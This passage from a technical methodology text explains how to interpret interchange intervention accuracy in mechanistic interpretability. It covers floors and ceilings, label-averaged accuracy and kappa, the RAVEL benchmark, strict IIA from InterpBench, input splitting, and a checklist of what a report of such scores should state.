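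Using task accuracy as the ceiling also distorts comparisons between sets of inputs. Keeping only the prompts that Alpaca answered correctly raised the IIA for Left and Right Boundary slightly, to 0.88, but it also raised the ceiling to 1.00. With a floor of 0.50, the rescaled score falls from 1.03 to 0.76. On the prompts that Alpaca got wrong, the ceiling is 0.00 and we estimate a floor of 0.35. The IIA of 0.71 is twice that floor, but the rescaled score is −1.03.

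The choice of floor can change how we judge a hypothesis. Bracket Identity's score is almost halfway to the ceiling when the floor comes from random directions, but less than a fifth of the way when it comes from the search in the untrained network. Mid-point Distance's rescaled score drops from 0.40 to 0.06. Neither of the higher floors is certain to apply to these two hypotheses, and a reader who sees only the rescaled score would not know that the choice of floor is in doubt.

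When the floor and the ceiling are close together, small errors in the IIA become large errors in the rescaled score. Suppose the floor is 0.82, the ceiling is 0.85 and the measured IIA is 0.84, which gives a rescaled score of 0.67. With 1,000 pairs, the sampling error of the IIA is about 2.3 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. Dividing by the gap of 0.03 gives a range for the rescaled score of about −0.1 to 1.4, which includes everything from no support to a perfect score. For Bracket Identity, where the gap is 0.25, the corresponding error is about 0.11 either way.

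### Averaging over labels, and Cohen's kappa

Two standard agreement measures adjust for uneven labels without a separately measured floor, but both need the number of matches for each label. In the AND network, for example, replacing H1 gives the right output on one of the four pairs labelled True and all twelve labelled False.

Label-averaged accuracy gives each label the same weight, however rare it is:

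½ × (1/4 + 12/12) = 62.5%.

A network that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this measure in any two-answer task, so unbalanced labels can't inflate its score. The score drops from 81.25% to 62.5% because the network fails to output True in three of the four cases where it should.

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement we would expect if outputs and labels kept their frequencies but had nothing to do with each other. That is the score after shuffling the labels, 71.9% for replacing H1, so

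kappa = (0.8125 − 0.719) / (1 − 0.719) = 0.33.

This is the rescaled IIA with a ceiling of 1.00 and the shuffled score as its floor. It measures how much of the agreement remains after accounting for the labels and the network's tendency to output False.

Neither measure corrects for a replacement that does nothing. The next table applies both to the procedures that set the floors for this network.

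| Procedure | IIA | Label-averaged accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always False | 75% | 50% | 0 |
| Untouched base | 75% | 66.7% | 0.33 |
| Source's own answer | 75% | 66.7% | 0.33 |
| Replacing H1 | 81.25% | 62.5% | 0.33 |
| Replacing H1, tilted by one degree | 87.5% | 75% | 0.60 |

Running the base input with no intervention scores higher than replacing H1 on label-averaged accuracy, and the two tie on kappa. It does well because the ordinary answer to the base input often matches the label, including on two of the four pairs labelled True. To see this, a researcher needs to split scores by whether the intervention should change the answer, as well as by label.

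The tilted direction gets one more pair right than H1 does. That pair adds 6.25 percentage points to the IIA but 12.5 to the label-averaged accuracy, and it almost doubles kappa. Any measure that gives extra weight to a rare label depends heavily on the few pairs that have it.

### Two benchmarks with built-in controls

*RAVEL* averages two scores, one for changing the target attribute and one for preserving the others. An intervention that does nothing therefore scores 50% if the model knows the facts and the two cities in each pair have different values for the target attribute. It scores higher if some pairs share a value, because the unchanged answer then matches the source city's answer too.

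The table gives some of the benchmark's results for the language model Llama2-7B. Researchers can test a method on entities, such as cities, that were absent from its training data, or on new prompt templates.

| What the method replaces | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Directions in which states vary most (PCA) | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
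| Directions from DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Directions from multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites the state as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given input. Ordinary DAS trains its directions only to change the target attribute. Multi-task DAS also trains them to leave the other attributes unchanged, so it optimises both halves of the score.

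The best score for whole-state patching, 40.5%, is hard to reconcile with a floor of 50%. *RAVEL* describes testing every method at the last token of the entity's name in all 32 layers and reporting the score from the best layer. After the final layer, a replacement at an earlier token cannot affect the answer, so whole-state patching there is equivalent to doing nothing. Its best score should therefore be at least the score for doing nothing. Either the model answered at most about 81% of the relevant test prompts correctly without an intervention, or the search left out the last layers.

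The sparse autoencoder's 48.6% is slightly worse than no intervention if the floor is 50%, but eight points better if the floor is 40.5%. DAS scores above both floors, though only 6.5 points above the 50% one. Running the model on the test prompts without any intervention would measure the floor directly, and a table of results should include that score.

The highest achievable score is also uncertain. All five supervised methods had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. If the model itself does not keep these attributes apart, no method can reach 100%. It therefore helps to split the score into one for changing the target attribute and one for preserving the others. For the country directions that multi-task DAS found, the first score was already fairly high at layer 8, while the second rose from 0.5 at that layer to 0.8 at layer 16.

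Mueller and colleagues create their controls through their choice of source inputs. Their hypothesis for multiple-choice questions has one variable for the position of the right answer and another for its letter. If the base question has choices A to D and the right answer is D, the source can put the right answer second, use the letters Q to T, or do both.

| What differs in the source | Source's own answer | Label for the position variable | Label for the letter variable |
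|---|---|---|---|
| Position | B | B | B |
| Letters | T | D | T |
| Both | R | B | R |

When only the position differs between base and source, the two variables predict the same output, so a success doesn't show which one the site carries. When only the letters differ, doing nothing gives the right output for the position variable. When both differ, the label for the position variable is B, but the base gives D and the source gives R, so doing nothing and copying everything both fail. Tasks with more than two answers often allow such pairs, and using them lowers both floors to zero.

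A high score for the letter variable means little, because the variable's label is always the source's own answer. Whole-state patching, which needs no training, scored 99% or 100% for it at the best layer. On school science questions in Gemma-2-2B, DAS scored at most 94%, less than whole-state patching. The position variable, for which DAS reached 88%, is the better test of a method.

Mueller and colleagues also give each method's average over layers and sets of pairs, and the ranking by average can differ from the ranking by best layer. For the letter variable in Gemma-2-2B, DAS averaged 88% and a method that selects individual neurons averaged 82%, but at their best layers the neuron method scored 99% and DAS scored 94%. Whole-state patching, which can't separate variables that share a site, did well in some layers but poorly on average.

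*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on the same benchmark, reports that non-linear methods substantially improved the locating of variables. Since flexible alignments can fit algorithms that a network doesn't use, a higher score could reflect a better account of the network or just more freedom in the search. *Whose Effect Is It?* raises a similar doubt and recommends whole-state patching as the reference for non-linear methods too.

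### Testing the parts outside the alignment

IIA tests only the sites in the alignment, so parts of the network outside it can affect the output without lowering the score. For example, suppose a network that should compute 3x + 2 has three internal numbers, a = 3x, g = x and h = −x, and outputs a + g + h + 2. On ordinary inputs, g and h always cancel, so the output is correct.

Suppose the high-level model has one variable, 3x, and the alignment matches it with a. With x = 1 in the base and x = 4 in the source, replacing a gives 12 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 14, as predicted. Every other pair also succeeds, so the IIA is 100%. But replacing g alone gives 3 + 4 − 1 + 2 = 8, although under the hypothesis g plays no part and the output should stay at 5.

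In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) measure strict interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tests in which the output stays the same after they replace a part outside the alignment. They built a benchmark of 86 small transformers with known algorithms, and trained the 16 main ones until both this score and ordinary interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on validation data. When they trained networks only for ordinary interchange interventions, some parts outside the intended algorithm still had large effects on the output.

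A network whose output does not depend on its internal state would score 100% on the strict measure, so the measure is useful only alongside ordinary IIA. Together, they test whether the chosen sites behave as hypothesized and whether anything else interferes.

### Splitting the inputs behind an intermediate score

An IIA of 0.78 could mean that a replacement fails at random on about a fifth of the pairs, or that it works on some kinds of input and not on others. Li and colleagues' method can distinguish these cases. They test every pair of inputs in both directions and link the two if both tests succeed. They then look for large groups of inputs in which at least 98% of the possible links are present.

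One site in the network that computes "(A and B) or C" scored about 0.78 for the final answer, and the groups differed in whether "A and B" was true. If the site carries only C, we can work out what to expect for each combination.

| "A and B" in the base | "A and B" in the source | Share of pairs | Expected IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 56.25% | 100% |
| True | True | 6.25% | 100% |
| False | True | 18.75% | 50% |
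| True | False | 18.75% | 50% |

No combination has an expected IIA near the overall 81%. The failures all come from pairs that mix the two groups.

Li and colleagues report a high IIA within both groups, but only the result for pairs where "A and B" is false is evidence for the hypothesis. When "A and B" is true in both inputs, the answer is always True, so leaving the site unchanged would also pass every test. When it is false in both, the answer changes in half of the pairs, and the intervention gets those pairs right only if the site carries C.

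The split also suggested how to improve the hypothesis. Li and colleagues added "A and B" as a variable of its own and found a site for it with a nearly perfect score. At an earlier site with a partial score for the same variable, splitting the inputs separated them by the value of A. The researchers concluded that the network computes "A and B" first and then combines it with C. It could instead have computed "(A or C) and (B or C)", which gives the same answer for every input.

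A high score within a group is partly guaranteed, because the method builds its groups from pairs that passed. To check that the boundary is real, Li and colleagues train a classifier to predict the group of a new input. For the lists of ten events, IIA within the group was 90% with the rule based on position and 98% with a classifier that used features of the model's internal state, so position accounts for most of the boundary but not all of it.

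A high score within a group can also be a sign of failure. Li and colleagues trained multi-task DAS to find the language spoken in a city in Llama-3.1-8B, and the IIA on new examples was only 14.3%. The split produced a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. Exchanging two cities from the same group should leave the language unchanged, so a replacement with no effect would score just as well. Most tests that required a change of language failed. Li and colleagues conclude that these directions don't represent language in general.

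### Sites where every network scores high

An IIA near 100% can be uninformative even when the floor is near zero. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) trained language models to perform a task through fewer internal connections. To check whether GPT-2 Small still used the known algorithm for indirect object identification, he compared the original model with two altered versions. For the condensed version, he trained a small set of added weights while removing connections. For the pruned version, he removed connections without changing the weights, stopping at a similar accuracy.

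The algorithm has an intermediate step, in which some attention heads suppress the repeated name, and a final step, in which other heads copy the remaining name to the output. The table gives the IIA for each step, measured on 200 pairs of prompts for each of three random seeds.

| What the intervention replaces | Condensed | Pruned | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that copy the name (output variable) | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
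| Heads that suppress the repeated name (intermediate variable) | 0.930 | 0.735 | 0.645 |
| Random connections, scored for the intermediate variable | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Connections chosen for a hypothesis about another task | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The three versions score almost the same on the output variable. With 200 pairs, the difference between 0.985 and 0.995 is two pairs. The heads that copy the name write the answer almost directly to the output, so replacing their contribution changes the answer regardless of how the model computed it. Any algorithm that ends by writing a name to the output would score about as high.

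Choosing a different floor can't separate the three scores, because they are all close to 1 and the controls are already close to zero. The researcher has to test an earlier step instead. At the intermediate variable, the condensed and original models differ by 28.5 percentage points, and their ranges over the three seeds don't overlap.

The gap still needs careful reading, because the condensed model was retrained and its 0.930 doesn't describe the original GPT-2. The original may score lower, at 0.645, because other heads contribute to the same computation. Size may also matter. When Senthil Kumar cut the pruned version down to the same number of connections as the condensed one, it fell to chance on the task in two of three seeds. In the third, it scored 0.845 on the intermediate variable, compared with 0.965 for the condensed model, which is a smaller gap.

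### What a report of IIA should state

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* gives several details that make its scores easier to interpret. The model compares two-digit numbers, but the paper scores only the next token, which is a single digit. It uses pairs with different first digits, about 90% of all possible pairs, so that this token is enough to identify the answer. It also checks that scoring the whole number gives similar results. Each pair appears in both orders, so the larger number comes first in exactly half of the prompts and favoring one position does not improve accuracy on the ordinary task.

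We needed most of our estimates of the price-tagging floors only because Wu and colleagues did not report the shares of Yes labels and changed pairs. The table lists what a reader needs and the mistake each item prevents.

| What to state | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| The share of pairs with each label, and the share of changed pairs | Taking a common label or an ineffective replacement for evidence of the variable |
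| The scores of the untouched base and of the source's own answer on the same pairs | Comparing the raw scores of hypotheses that have different floors |
| The number of matches for each label, on changed and unchanged pairs | Overlooking that the network gets only one kind of answer right |
| The best score of an equally large search on a control | Crediting the network with something that the search can fit anywhere |
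| The rule for counting a match, with task accuracy under the same rule | Mistaking a more lenient rule for an improvement in the network |
| The task accuracy before filtering, and the share of inputs that filtering removed | Comparing filtered with unfiltered scores, or applying the result to the whole task |
| The effect and accuracy of whole-state patching at the same site | Reading an exaggerated effect as a more precise location |
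| A separate score for each variable, including at least one intermediate step | Treating success at the output as support for the whole algorithm |
| The effect of replacing parts outside the alignment | Assuming that the named sites do all the work |
| The number of sites and seeds, the average as well as the best score, and the number of test pairs | Taking the luckiest result as typical |
| The kinds of input on which the failures occur | Reading a score of 0.78 as the same partial success everywhere |
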